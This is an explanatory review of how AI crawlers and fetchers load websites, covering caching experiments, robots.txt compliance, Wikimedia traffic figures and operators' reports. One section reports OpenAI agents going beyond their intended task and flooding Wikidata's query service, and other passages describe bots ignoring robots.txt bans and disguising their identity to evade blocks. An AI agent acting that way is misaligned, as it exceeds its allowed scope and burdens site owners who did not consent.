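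The apps that people use directly were less consistent. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant reused pages across different users' accounts in all three trials, and Grok did so in two of three. Gemini reused a page only for the same user. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time.

How much reuse helps the origin server depends on the page. Reuse saves nothing on an obscure page that one person asks about once, and such pages are the most likely to miss the site's cache. It avoids the most requests for popular pages, but a site with a good cache already serves those with little work. A small site without a cache is spared all the work of each avoided request. The same applies to pages that the owner has marked as unsuitable for storing, because a CDN that follows the instruction has to go back to the origin for every visit. The services mostly ignored such instructions,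 and xAI's answered from its old copy.

Site owners give up some control over their pages in exchange for this saving. After Chen and colleagues changed a page, Anthropic's and xAI's answers could describe the old version for a day or more. When a page failed and was then repaired, Anthropic's service did not request it again during the roughly 11 hours of the test. This spared the server while the page was broken but kept the page out of answers after the repair. From 17 October, during the study, Anthropic's fetcher began requesting pages marked "no-store" again for each question, so owners who use that mark get fresher answers but also more requests.

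Chen and colleagues' figure of one request per question for OpenAI and Anthropic is a minimum, because each question named a single page. An assistant that has to search for an answer may open many pages. They cite an audit of ChatGPT and Claude by Sayyid and others, in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. Chen and colleagues also ran their tests on new websites that nobody else used, and the services may treat established sites differently.

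### Stricter rules in robots.txt

Some bots read robots.txt, and Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested how these bots respond to it in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. In early 2025 they changed the file every two weeks on a busy website at their university, Duke. The original file closed only a few minor pages to bots. The next version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, another allowed them into a single section of the site, and the last banned them from every page. At the university's request, the two strictest versions exempted eight bots, mainly from search engines.

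Kim, Bock and colleagues scored the delay rule by the share of a bot's gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other rules, they used the share of the bot's requests that went to permitted addresses. Bots may always read robots.txt, so one that requests only that file during a total ban scores 100%.

| Bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
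| All bots that gave a known name | 62% | 31% | 26% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, users' questions) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, AI search) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

On average, bots complied less as the rules became stricter. OpenAI's two bots also complied less at first, sending most of their requests outside the one permitted section, but they and Anthropic's bot obeyed the total ban completely. The average is low largely because general-purpose download tools scored close to zero. It also gives more weight to bots that send more requests, so bots that ignore a ban count far more than bots that obey it by staying away. The 26% describes the requests that still arrived under the ban and is a poor measure of how many companies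 obeyed it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues summarise an earlier, smaller test by Liu and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Seven AI bots visited the test site. The six that had promised to respect robots.txt did so, but Bytespider, which had made no such promise, ignored the file.

The 62% score for the delay rule overstates its effect, because many bots already left 30 seconds between requests under the original file, and a bot that came only once automatically counted as compliant. Comparing each bot with its own earlier behaviour is more informative. GPTBot slowed down by a statistically significant amount, and ClaudeBot did not. This difference matters to site owners worried about load, because the delay rule is the only one of the three that spreads out a bot's requests while still allowing it to fetch every page.

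The site received 113,601 visits under the original file and 113,060 under the total ban. These totals include human readers, exempt search engines and programs that hide their identity, so they don't measure each AI company's activity. Request counts for named bots can also be misleading. Training bots and other AI data collectors sent 1,862 requests under the delay rule and 1,822 under the ban, but their load on the site fell because 77% of the later requests were for robots.txt, a small text file that takes almost no resources to send.

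Because the four robots.txt files ran one after another on a single site, a bot that changed its habits for some other reason would look as if it were reacting to the rules. YisouSpider, a search engine's bot, greatly increased its activity on the university's sites in mid-March for no reason that Kim, Bock and colleagues could identify. Two weeks may also be too short for some bots to notice a new file. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers consistently checked robots.txt at least once a week, and 15 of the 47 bots in the total-ban test never opened the file. Some rule-breakers may also have been impostors, since requests in the name of 18 well-known bots came from unexpected networks, though usually only a handful for each bot.

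The results are also out of date. Kim, Bock and colleagues list ChatGPT-User among the bots whose owners promised to respect robots.txt, and in early 2025 it obeyed when the file banned it. By the time Chen and colleagues ran their tests in autumn 2026, it no longer requested the file.

### Real traffic and real costs

Zhang and colleagues set the share of AI requests in their cache at 25%, and Chen and colleagues prompted the visits to their servers by asking the questions themselves, so neither experiment shows how many requests a real site would receive. The saving from reuse depends on how many people ask about the same page within the same half hour or day, which only the AI companies can see. Records from live networks do show that AI requests miss caches outside the laboratory. Fastly's *AI traffic grew 6.5x faster than human traffic this year* (2026) reports that over 51% of AI requests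 needed the origin server in May 2026, against less than 9% of human ones.

None of these experiments measured hosting bills, the processor time a cache miss uses or the hours staff spend blocking crawlers. Kim, Seo and Jeong state that they tested neither delays nor monetary costs. Chen and colleagues' standard test page was a 2-kilobyte text file, which any server can easily send six times, but six simultaneous requests for a page assembled from a database could keep a small site's server busy for seconds.

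## What traffic records show about AI crawlers

Some of the most detailed published figures on how many pages crawlers request come from the Wikimedia Foundation, whose sites receive about 25 billion page views a month.

### Wikimedia's most expensive traffic

In April 2025 Mueller and colleagues reported that the bandwidth used to download Wikimedia's images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attribute the growth largely to programs that copy Wikimedia Commons, a library of 144 million free files, to supply AI models with images. They found that bots generated about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most resource-intensive traffic, the requests that miss the cache and go to a main data centre.

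The engineers noticed the imbalance while moving some of their systems. A web browser normally runs a page's JavaScript, the small programs that make menus and buttons work, while a simple crawler just saves the page. Only a fraction of the visitors behind the resource-intensive requests ran JavaScript, and the rest were counted as bots. This test misses bots that control a real browser, because they also run JavaScript, which is one reason to treat 65% as a minimum. It also counts people who have switched JavaScript off as bots, but few people do that.

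The two percentages give the relative cost of a bot's page view. Of every 100 page views, bots make 35 and people 65. If the expensive traffic is also set at 100 units, then:

bots: 65 units / 35 views = 1.86 units per view

people: 35 units / 65 views = 0.54 units per view

A bot's page view therefore causes about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as a person's. This figure is rough because the Foundation uses a separate filter to sort page views into human and automated, and some bots get past it. If bots really made 45% of page views, the ratio would be 2.3. Petrillo and Müller also describe the 65% as covering "all available access points", so some of those requests may not be page views.

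Mueller and colleagues describe a slowdown on Wikipedia after the former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English article had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the site handled easily. But many visitors also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of its internet connections were full, and pages loaded slowly for some readers until engineers rerouted the traffic.

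People watching a video caused that surge, but crawlers had already used up spare capacity. Suppose a connection can carry 100 gigabits a second and normally carries 40. A popular video that adds another 40 fits easily. If crawlers have raised the normal load by half, to 60, the same video fills the connection. Mueller and colleagues don't say how full the real connections would have been without crawlers, so the crawlers' share of the delay is unknown.

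### The missing bulk download

The Foundation publishes Wikipedia's text as dumps, large files that anyone can download with far less strain on the servers than millions of page requests. It had published no such dump of Commons media for over a decade, as HaeB, a Wikipedia editor who writes for its community newspaper, *The Signpost*, pointed out in a comment on the article by Mueller and colleagues. HaeB argued that the Foundation was partly to blame for the scraping because companies that wanted the images had no approved way to get them in bulk.

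In its updated rules for bots, the Foundation asks each bot to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second, which makes bulk copying even slower. At a Foundation event in May 2025, a participant from Wikimedia Finland described copying Commons as a three-month project involving about a petabyte (a million gigabytes), according to the notes in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*. At the requested limit, downloading a petabyte would take about ten years, though the Foundation allows exceptions.

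Mueller replied to HaeB that crawler operators want tools that work on any website, not a special method for Wikimedia. Bots were also scraping the Foundation's bug tracker and code review site, along with material it already offered in dumps or through its paid service. Mueller accepted that a media dump might help volunteers and researchers. At the May event, Foundation staff said more firmly that a Commons dump would not solve the problem, because text dumps had not stopped bots from scraping text.

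That is a good answer for ordinary pages, but a weaker one for the 50% rise in bandwidth, which came from media files that were not available as a dump. Some companies would probably have used a media dump, but nobody knows how many.

### How much of the load is new

HaeB returned to the figures in a December 2025 comment on *The "bigg" bosses*, by Kolbe, Bri and HaeB. Bots already made about 27% of Wikimedia's page views in December 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT appeared. Even polite crawlers open unpopular pages, so they would always have been overrepresented in the expensive traffic. Mueller and colleagues gave no earlier figure to compare with the 65%.

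The 2020 share gives a rough estimate of the change. For each human page view, bots made 0.37 views in 2020 and 0.54 in 2025, an increase of 46%. If a bot's view was already 3.4 times as expensive as a person's in 2020, bots caused about 56% of the expensive traffic that year. If human views stayed constant, the growth in bot views since then would have raised total expensive traffic by about a quarter. That increase is substantial, but much of the 65% that bots caused in 2025 would already have existed in 2020.

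HaeB had seen no attempt to estimate the cost of the extra load and suspected that it was a tiny part of the Foundation's budget. But one of the Foundation's goals for 2026–27 is to halve the time that the roughly 40 engineers who keep its sites running spend fighting scrapers, as Datta (2026) explains in *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*. Another is to keep enough spare capacity to serve popular media to people without major incidents.

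### Bots counted as readers

Much of an apparent rise in Wikimedia's readership in May 2025 came from bots, engineers concluded in *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), a thread on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public bug tracker. Page views attributed to people were 9% higher than a year earlier, and in Brazil they had risen by 440%, to 1.5 billion.

The Foundation's filter classed any visitor with fewer than ten page views in a given period as a person before applying any other test. The bots kept changing their names and addresses, so each apparent visitor stayed below ten. But they also requested many pages that compare two versions of an article, which readers rarely open and crawlers reach by following every link they find. When many visitors requested comparisons for the same article within a short time, the engineers treated them as a single group of bots.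 In an early test, this method removed 3% to 4% of supposed readers on an ordinary day in April and about 85% on 25 May, when the bot traffic peaked.

The Foundation then recounted its page views for March to August. Human visits in recent months had fallen by about 8% from the year before, rather than grown, according to heise online's German news report *Wikipedia*. Mueller and colleagues put bots' share of page views at 35% before the recount, so that figure may be too low.

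Even with the new filter, page views attributed to people jumped again on 1 November 2025 across Wikipedias in languages that use the Latin alphabet. An editor of the Afrikaans edition reported that the January 2026 figures were "even worse". In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*, an engineer says bots probably caused the jump. The Wikimedia Foundation's (2026) draft annual plan, published in April, refers to "unprecedented increases in bot traffic". These sources don't identify who runs the bots or why. Disguised crawlers may be collecting training data, but they could also be working for search engines or companies that resell data.

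### OpenAI's agents and the Wikidata outage

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found activity on its sites by OpenAI's "rogue" agents. These programs, which use a language model to carry out a series of steps on their own, had gone beyond what they were meant to do. They crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets researchers and developers search Wikimedia's database of facts. The Foundation said this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers were using data more than 20 hours old, as reported in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

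Hundreds of thousands of queries is a small number compared with Wikimedia's billions of page views, but a single query can require searching a very large database. The Foundation was already planning to replace the query service's software with something more robust, so weaknesses in the old software may have contributed to the outage. OpenAI said it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. The incident is unusual because the traffic clearly came from a language model's maker, though it is less certain that the traffic caused the outage.

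### Automated traffic across large networks

Companies that protect or speed up websites see the traffic of many sites at once. Their estimates of the share that bots send differ widely:

| Source | What it counts | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Imperva, 2024 | All requests to its customers, including those between programs | 51% |
| Imperva, 2025 | The same | Above 53% |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | Requests for web pages only | 57.5% |
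| TechnologyChecker, third quarter of 2026 | All web requests | 35.5% |

The Imperva and Cloudflare figures come from *terms.txt* (2026) by Chowdhury, who warns that they are not directly comparable. The last row is from TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which compiles traffic statistics.

Much of the gap between 35.5% and 57.5% can come from counting different things. Suppose 100 people and 100 bots each open one web page. Each person's browser also requests nine images and scripts, while the bots request only the page. The bots then make half of the page requests but only 9% of all requests. Page requests are the more useful measure for a site owner worried about database load, because caches can usually serve the images and scripts.

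The companies also have different customers, and sites that buy bot protection may attract more bots to begin with. The headline figure from Fastly, the CDN whose cache-miss rates appeared among the controlled tests, isn't comparable with the others because it compares the growth of AI and human traffic rather than giving the share of traffic that comes from bots. Imperva, Cloudflare and Fastly all sell bot protection, so high figures for bot traffic help their business.

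Changes within one company's series are more reliable than comparisons between companies. TechnologyChecker's figure for the automated share of traffic rose from 30.1% to 35.5% in a year, and Imperva's rose by about two percentage points. Both series cover all automated traffic, so they do not show how much of the growth comes from language models.

### Training, search and users' questions

Cloudflare also sorts AI bots by purpose. Wildani and Ahmad attribute 80% of the traffic from AI bots that identify themselves to crawlers. Among crawlers that work only for AI services, Chowdhury reports that training rose from 72% of requests in July 2024 to 79% in July 2025, while search fell from 26% to 17%. Everything else, including fetching pages to answer a user's question, made up about 2% of requests in July 2024 and 4% in July 2025.

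Cloudflare's newer figures cover a wider group of crawlers that includes mixed-purpose ones such as Googlebot. Within this group, training's share of requests more than doubled, from 22% in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. Mixed-purpose crawlers made more than 36% of requests in June 2026, leaving less than 12% for search and users' questions combined. The 79% training share from July 2025 excluded mixed-purpose crawlers, so comparing it with the 52% would wrongly suggest that training's share had fallen.

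User-triggered fetching therefore looks like a small part of the load, but these figures probably understate its share. Cloudflare can only sort bots it recognises, and some fetchers, such as the one xAI used in the tests by Chen and colleagues, look like human readers. Training dominates the count partly because one crawl can fetch a whole site, while a user's question usually leads to fetches of only a few pages.

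### Pages crawled per visitor sent back

Since July 2025 Cloudflare has published a crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages that a company's crawlers request for each visit that its services send to a website. Chowdhury collected the values:

| Company | July 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 38,000 | About 4,600 in late June, under 2,000 in July |
| OpenAI | Near 1,100 | High hundreds |
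| Perplexity | 194 | Near 190 |
| Google | | Near 5 |

Anthropic's ratio fell by more than 99% in eighteen months, from 286,000 in January 2025. The latest part of the fall came as the company split its traffic among bots with different purposes, and Chowdhury doesn't establish how much of that drop reflects less crawling or more visitors. The ratio also changes greatly from week to week. In one week of June 2025 it was about 70,900.

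Visits from phone and desktop apps often lack the header that names the site a reader came from, so referral counts may understate how many readers AI companies send to websites. Referrals also depend on how people use a product. AI World observes that many people use Claude for automated tasks in which it reads pages without showing the user any links, while someone using ChatGPT in a browser is more likely to click through to a source.

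A crawler with a high ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred can put less load on websites than one with a low ratio. A company that crawls 2 million pages and refers 1,000 visitors has a ratio of 2,000. A search engine that crawls 50 million pages and refers 10 million visitors has a ratio of 5 but makes 25 times as many requests.

Sites can lose visitors from Google even though its ratio is low. The Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result in 8% of the visits where an AI summary appeared and 15% of those without one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, since Google may show them for questions that need no further reading. If the summaries did cause it, sites lost visitors without any change in how much Google crawled them.

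### False names

Several of these statistics rely on the names bots give. Site owners can check a name against the network the request came from, because companies such as OpenAI publish the addresses their bots use. In a technical talk quoted by Kolbe and colleagues, Giuseppe Lavagetto, one of the Wikimedia engineers who wrote the April 2025 article, reported that most traffic labeled as ChatGPT's, Anthropic's or Meta's bot came from "a myriad of small and large cloud providers", not from OpenAI or Anthropic. He said the same was true of all the major crawlers.

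The finding applies to Wikimedia in 2025 and may not hold elsewhere. Kim, Bock and colleagues also found impostors on Duke University's websites, but usually only a few fake requests for each bot. Wikipedia is a much more valuable target, and scrapers there may pose as a well-known company's bot in the hope of getting past rules that favour known companies. Either way, a site owner who bills OpenAI for every request made under its bots' names would probably be charging it for other people's crawling.

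The impostors may still be collecting text for language models. Kolbe and colleagues point out that Wikimedia's statements did not make clear how much of the burden came from the largest companies and how much from smaller start-ups. The large companies do not always know their own share either. Petrillo and Müller found that several teams in one company may copy the same material without knowing about each other.

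Other bots hide by not identifying themselves as bots. Semlab's *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (2025) describes a small site where only 15% of traffic identified itself as automated, although the site plainly did not have hundreds of human readers a minute. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its official crawler. Undeclared bots make AI crawling look smaller than it is, while Lavagetto's impostors make the best-known companies' share of it look larger.

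### Tracing scrapers with planted facts

A site's log doesn't show where a page goes after a bot has taken it. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced chatbots' answers back to the bots that had collected the information. They set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, and varied ten details on each site from visitor to visitor. One bot might receive a page that gave Alice's hometown as New York, and another a page that gave it as Los Angeles. If a chatbot's answer later included Los Angeles, the information had come from the second bot's visit.

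Seiden and colleagues left the sites online for two months, then asked 22 chatbots about them in March and April 2026. They linked a chatbot to a bot only when at least two details matched, and estimated the chance of two accidental matches at about one in a million. They identified a source for 18 of the 22. The other four, including DeepSeek, returned nothing about the sites.

ChatGPT, Gemini and several other chatbots repeated details that their makers' declared bots had collected. Six chatbots, including Grok, Qwen and Kimi, repeated details served to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. The details Kimi repeated had been served under a series of browser names, which Seiden and colleagues suspect is a way to avoid detection.

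About half of the 18 chatbots used details collected by another company's search engine. Claude's came from Brave's crawler, an arrangement that was already known, while Grok, Perplexity and Qwen returned details that only Googlebot had collected. Seiden and colleagues checked which networks these visits came from and found that the bots did belong to the search engines. These chatbots apparently used search results instead of visiting the sites.

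A site's costs are hard to divide between search and language models because one visit from Googlebot can supply Google's search engine, Gemini and several competitors' chatbots. The site handles fewer requests than if each company sent its own crawler, as it also does when AI services reuse pages they have already fetched. But the site's log records the visit as search, so a count of AI bots leaves it out. An owner who wanted to keep pages out of all these chatbots might also have to leave Google's index and lose the readers it sends.

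Chatbots can also keep using old copies of a site after it goes offline or bans bots. Seiden and colleagues took ten of the sites offline and banned all bots from the other ten through robots.txt. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating the planted details from both groups. This doesn't prove that any bot disobeyed the ban, because the details could have come from earlier copies. Only Duck.ai, the assistant of the search engine DuckDuckGo, stopped using both groups of sites and resumed when they reopened.

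The experiment links chatbots to bots but does not measure how many requests each chatbot causes. It covers pages used to answer questions, not those used for training, and all the questions came from one university's network. On average, each of the 20 new sites had 592 different visitors, counted by name and network, and most were bots. Seiden and colleagues had submitted the sites to search engines and linked to them from other pages, so a site that nobody promotes might attract fewer visitors.

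## What site operators report: individual cases and surveys

Most evidence of what site owners pay to handle requests, and of how much working time their staff lose, comes from the owners themselves, in blog posts, status pages and survey answers. Server logs show the number of requests but not these costs.

### A bandwidth bill at Read the Docs

Read the Docs hosts manuals for open-source software. According to its *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024), one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped web pages in May 2024, including almost 10 terabytes in a single day. The bandwidth cost the site more than $5,000.

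The crawler had a bug that made it download the same files repeatedly, and it never checked whether a file had changed since its last visit. Staff give the example of a 5.9-megabyte file that had last changed in 2021. At that size, 73 terabytes comes to about 12 million downloads.

Read the Docs' own set-up contributed to the bill. The crawler used an old address that redirected to a download page that Read the Docs, for security reasons, did not cache, so every repeat download came from servers whose bandwidth it pays for. Read the Docs pays nothing for files served from its CDN's cache, so with a working cache the same bug might have cost it almost nothing.

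Staff reported the bug to the company behind the crawler, which paid for the bandwidth, but only because somebody had noticed the traffic, traced it and asked. In June a second program used Facebook's content downloader to take 10 terabytes. An email to the contact address bounced, and Read the Docs could not tell whether Meta, Facebook's owner, was crawling the site or somebody else was using its tool.

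Read the Docs then blocked every bot that Cloudflare classes as an AI crawler, and downloads of these files fell from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200. Staff estimated that the traffic would cost about $50 a day, or $1,500 a month, if all of it reached the origin servers. The actual cost was probably lower because the cache would have served some requests, though many of the files are requested so rarely that their cached copies have usually expired. Amazon and Cloudflare sponsor the site with a limited number of credits each year, so the traffic would first cause those credits to run out early.

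Read the Docs complains about the bill and the time its staff spent dealing with abuse, but not about slow pages for readers. It has unusually good evidence that an AI company made the largest download, because the crawler identified itself and its owner accepted responsibility.

### Lost working time at SourceHut and Fedora

SourceHut is a small subscription service where programmers store and discuss their code. In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025) describes spending between 20% and 100% of the working week fending off crawlers for several months. The site had dozens of brief outages a week. Several urgent projects slipped by weeks or months, and the defences sometimes turned away real users.

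The crawlers requested the pages that take a code host the most work to generate. One type, "git blame", shows who last changed each line of a file, and the server has to search the file's history to build it. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 recorded changes can have up to 10 million such pages, one for each file at each point in the project's history. A crawler that follows every link may request them all.

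Konstantin Ryabitsev-Prime, who runs the servers for the Linux kernel's source code, wrote that DeVault wasn't making it up and that dealing with bots had become constant work there too. But SourceHut's trouble eased within months. DeVault and Hoffman (2025) report in *What's cooking on SourceHut?* that by the end of May 2025, a program that tests visitors' browsers had brought the crawlers under control and DeVault was again doing mostly planned work.

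Customers did not pay for the episode directly. When SourceHut proposed higher prices that December, DeVault (2025), in *Proposed price increases for SourceHut*, attributed the increase to inflation since 2018 and a wish to invest, and described the business as profitable. DeVault's March post also describes trouble that careless automated traffic caused the small code host before AI companies took an interest in it. Two years earlier, a Google service for the Go programming language had been copying terabytes of projects from SourceHut every day.

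Fedora, a project that builds a free operating system based on Linux, has had similar trouble on a larger scale. In December 2025, one of its administrators wrote in *Scrapers and ideas for how to deal with them* (Fenzi, 2025) that scrapers were wearing out the staff and overloading three services that hold source code and software builds. The network connections had spare capacity, but the processors were strained because the scrapers requested pages that needed a database search or asked the server to read and compress a code archive.

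A program in front of Fedora's code site checked whether the server was responding. If an answer took more than ten seconds, the program marked the site as down and showed every visitor an error page. According to Fedora Project's *Resolved Outages* (2025), the site was slow for an hour and a half on 6 December while scrapers worked through its history and "blame" pages. Administrators closed those pages to everyone and told contributors to download a copy of the code instead.

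Fenzi had already added processors to the code site's server and moved another service to a bigger machine, which helped. Fenzi gives no price for either. When a participant asked for rough figures on Fedora's traffic with and without scrapers, Fenzi had none available. Another participant warned that all other infrastructure work was coming to a stop and that the people doing it were burning out. The problem persisted in June 2026, when Flock to Fedora, the project's annual conference, included a talk on scrapers, *scrapers gotta scrape scrape scrape* (2026).

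### Small sites and slow pages

The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, tests the water in the state's streams and lakes and publishes the results. Hoetzlein (2025), in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip*, counted more than 150,000 page hits on the institute's site in 20 days and estimated that 80% to 95% came from AI crawlers and other bots. Pages loaded more slowly for people using the site.

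That is only about one request every 12 seconds. Almost any server can handle evenly spaced requests for simple pages at that rate, so the slowdown probably came from bursts or from pages that take a long time to build. Many of the bots stayed within the usual rate limits, and some spread their requests over several machines. The Community Science Institute's *Terms of Use* likewise blame the combined effect of crawlers that may each be well behaved.

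The institute lets anyone use its data, including to train AI models, and offers the whole collection as a download, but crawlers still went through its site page by page. In Wikimedia's case, a critic had argued that companies scraped images partly because no such download existed.

By the end of September 2025, Pratt Institute's Semantic Lab was receiving about a million requests a day on a modest server with two processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, according to the lab. Pages timed out, and the server ran out of memory over several days until the staff restarted it. The lab's database software offers a page for every past version of every entry, as well as pages comparing the versions, so a crawler that follows every link can go on almost without end.

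Readers of Cortes Currents, a local news site in British Columbia, saw a "page not found" message when bots visited in large numbers. The site gets somewhat more than 10,000 visits in a busy month. On one day in November, almost 1,000 visits came from the Chinese city of Lanzhou and nearly 500 from Singapore, together over four times the daily average for a busy month. Cortes Currents admits that its site needs upgrading, and it has no proof that the bots came from AI companies.

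EN World, a news site and forum for tabletop role-playing games, slowed down badly in September 2026. Its owner, Russ Morrissey, blamed waves of up to 90,000 AI bots in a statement quoted in full in *Tabletop news portal EN World fights server slowdowns under 90,000 AI bots* (Girdwood, 2026). Morrissey said staff were trying to block the bots, but gave no cost and did not explain how staff had counted the bots or recognised them as AI. Girdwood, who owns another small gaming site, adds that such surges bring small publishers extra hosting charges and emergency subscriptions to security services. This is plausible, but Girdwood gives no figures.

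### How operators decided that the bots were AI

PatronView is a database of 1.5 million American donors to museums and other institutions. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports that the site's server delivered 1.28 million pages in one week, while its visitor statistics recorded 5,977 page views. The statistics count only visitors whose browsers run JavaScript, so they miss people who block analytics scripts. Even if half of all readers blocked them, people would account for less than 1% of the pages.

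Some of the traffic came from crawlers that identified themselves. Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day and had never sent the site a visitor. At that rate it would request about 819,000 pages in a week, almost two thirds of the week's total. In June, Anthropic's crawlers read 35,000 pages for each visitor Claude sent, more than ten times the ratio PatronView quotes from Cloudflare. The site has about 500 visitors a day, so a few more referrals could change that ratio a great deal.

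The requests in the largest surge carried no such label. On 22 April 2026 the site received 3.6 million requests from 361,844 addresses, nearly all in China, where it has almost no readers. The location is good evidence that the requests came from bots, but it doesn't show who wanted the pages. PatronView had earlier struggled with crawlers from companies that sell data to marketers. It also scrapes public documents itself, a few times a year, to collect its information. The owner describes the burden as a year of fighting bots.

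The operator of Diaspora, a social network made up of many independently run servers, found that language model crawlers made up 70% of the traffic to the project's websites, according to Schubert (2025) in *Dynamic Denial of Crawlers*. About a quarter of all traffic carried OpenAI's name, 15% Amazon's and 4.3% Anthropic's, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted by highplainsdem (2025) in *Open source devs say AI crawlers dominate traffic*. These declared names account for only about 44% of all traffic, short of the 70% total, and some of the requests may have come from impostors, which the Wikimedia engineers found to be common on their own sites.

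One commenter on an internet forum doubted Schubert's account, pointing to archived copies of robots.txt on Diaspora's wiki that seemed to have stayed the same through November and December 2024. Schubert, posting as denschub, had said that the file was different when the bot read it. The dispute affects whether the crawlers broke the site's rules, but not whether they visited. Nearly all the crawling stopped after the original post attracted attention, and Schubert doesn't know why, so the 70% figure applies only to a limited period.

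A later wave hit another site that Schubert runs. Over 206 hours between late June and early July 2025, it received 2.7 million requests from 1.3 million addresses, or about two from each. More than half the addresses were in Brazil. The visitors downloaded no images or style sheets and claimed to use browsers that were long out of date, and most came from countries where the site had no users. The traffic averaged 3.6 requests a second, which annoyed Schubert but did not bring the site down.

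All these signs suggest that the traffic was automated, but none links it to a language model. Schubert first wrote that its purpose was a mystery, then added that a security researcher who had studied a similar case thought it very likely to be a crawling network, "most likely for LLMs". A count of bots is also a poor measure of load. If EN World's 90,000 bots were addresses that each sent two requests, they made 180,000 requests, which a server could handle easily over a day but perhaps not in ten minutes.

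Other operators inferred the same thing from similar evidence. DeVault, an outspoken opponent of language models, saw requests from tens of thousands of mostly residential IP addresses, each sending no more than one request in any period measured. Fenzi suspected that the traffic came through free browser add-ons whose makers sell access to their users' connections, but called this speculation. In a conversation started by Jonathan Corbet, the editor of a Linux news site, the kernel.org administrator estimated that over 95% of kernel.org's traffic came from "greedy llm bots", but did not explain the basis for the estimate.

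Hoetzlein states the limit most clearly. The method used for the Community Science Institute can't distinguish a search engine from a company collecting training data. It ignores what visitors request and looks only for patterns that people rarely produce, such as visits that continue all night or for more than five days in a row. Hoetzlein wrote a program that blocks such visitors and calculated that it would have removed 94% of the traffic. This matches the estimate of 80% to 95% but is weak support for it, because Hoetzlein chose the program's thresholds and made the estimate from the same log. The institute's location is stronger evidence for the estimate, because few people outside New York State need its water measurements, yet the visitors came from all over the world.

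Language models may also add to the traffic in a way that can't be seen in any log. James MacGregor of the Canadian Research Knowledge Network, which looks after 65 million images of historical documents, points out in a report by Amell (2025) that people with little experience can now have an AI tool write a crawler for them. They may not know that it should pause between requests, so a language model can help cause the load even when no AI company is collecting the pages.

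### Surveys of museums, libraries and repositories

*Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025) reports an April 2025 survey of galleries, libraries, archives and museums by the GLAM-E Lab, which helps such institutions open their collections online. The survey received 43 answers from Europe, North America and Oceania. Traffic had risen at 39 of the institutions, and 27 of these blamed bots for at least part of the increase. Another seven thought bots might be responsible, three did not, and two had no way to measure it. Weinberg followed up with 17 interviews, eight of them by email.

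Weinberg says the 27 blamed AI training bots. The questionnaire's title included "AI-Related Bot Activity", but the question itself asked only about "bot traffic". Some respondents had clear evidence, such as a list of named crawlers in their statistics. Others inferred this from the visitors' behaviour, and Weinberg concludes that attribution is "more art than science".

In the interviews, staff described long quiet periods and sudden surges. One collection normally had about 500 visits a day, but roughly once a month it had around 10,000. Another respondent reported something like a three-minute attack every day. A chart from a third shows a server using less than a quarter of its processing power until bots arrived and pushed it to 100%. Staff restarted the server, but its processor use went straight back to 100%. The load returned to normal when the bots finished, within about 35 minutes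 of the start of the surge.

Many institutions noticed nothing until their site failed, because common visitor statistics such as Google Analytics leave out known bots. *Are AI Bots Knocking Digital Collections Offline* (2025), an interview about the survey in The Scholarly Kitchen, gives the example of a first swarm that raises a server's load from 15% to 35% and a later one that raises it to 90%. In the simple queue from the theory section, an average request takes about 1.2 times as long at 15% load as on an idle server, 1.5 times as long at 35% and 10 times as long at 90%, so the site's readers would notice only the later swarm.

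Crawlers also search library catalogues, which takes far more work for a server than sending a finished page. The University of North Carolina library handled about 15 searches for "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, then 11,329 on 4 December alone, from thousands of IP addresses.

Nearly all of the respondents had spent more staff time on bots, and some had also paid for more capacity. Institutions that rent servers from a cloud company can add capacity easily for a higher bill, while others have to buy machines or rebuild their systems. One respondent hosted its collection on Amazon's cloud, paid Amazon for protection against bots, and found that bots were coming from Amazon's cloud too.

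A company that hosts collections for other institutions had raised its fees by 10% to cover the extra traffic. Such fees can pass the cost on to museums whose own sites have had no trouble. But Weinberg also found institutions that had lost almost nothing, because they belonged to large consortia, had just upgraded their systems or already paid for protection. Seven of the 43 were taking no measures against bots.

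The second survey covers open repositories, the sites where universities publish research papers free of charge. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) surveyed its members in the same month. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports 66 responses, 44 of them from Europe, Canada and the United States. According to Knowledgespeak's *COAR survey highlights disruption caused by AI bots in open repositories*, more than 90% of respondents encountered AI bots regularly, often more than once a week.

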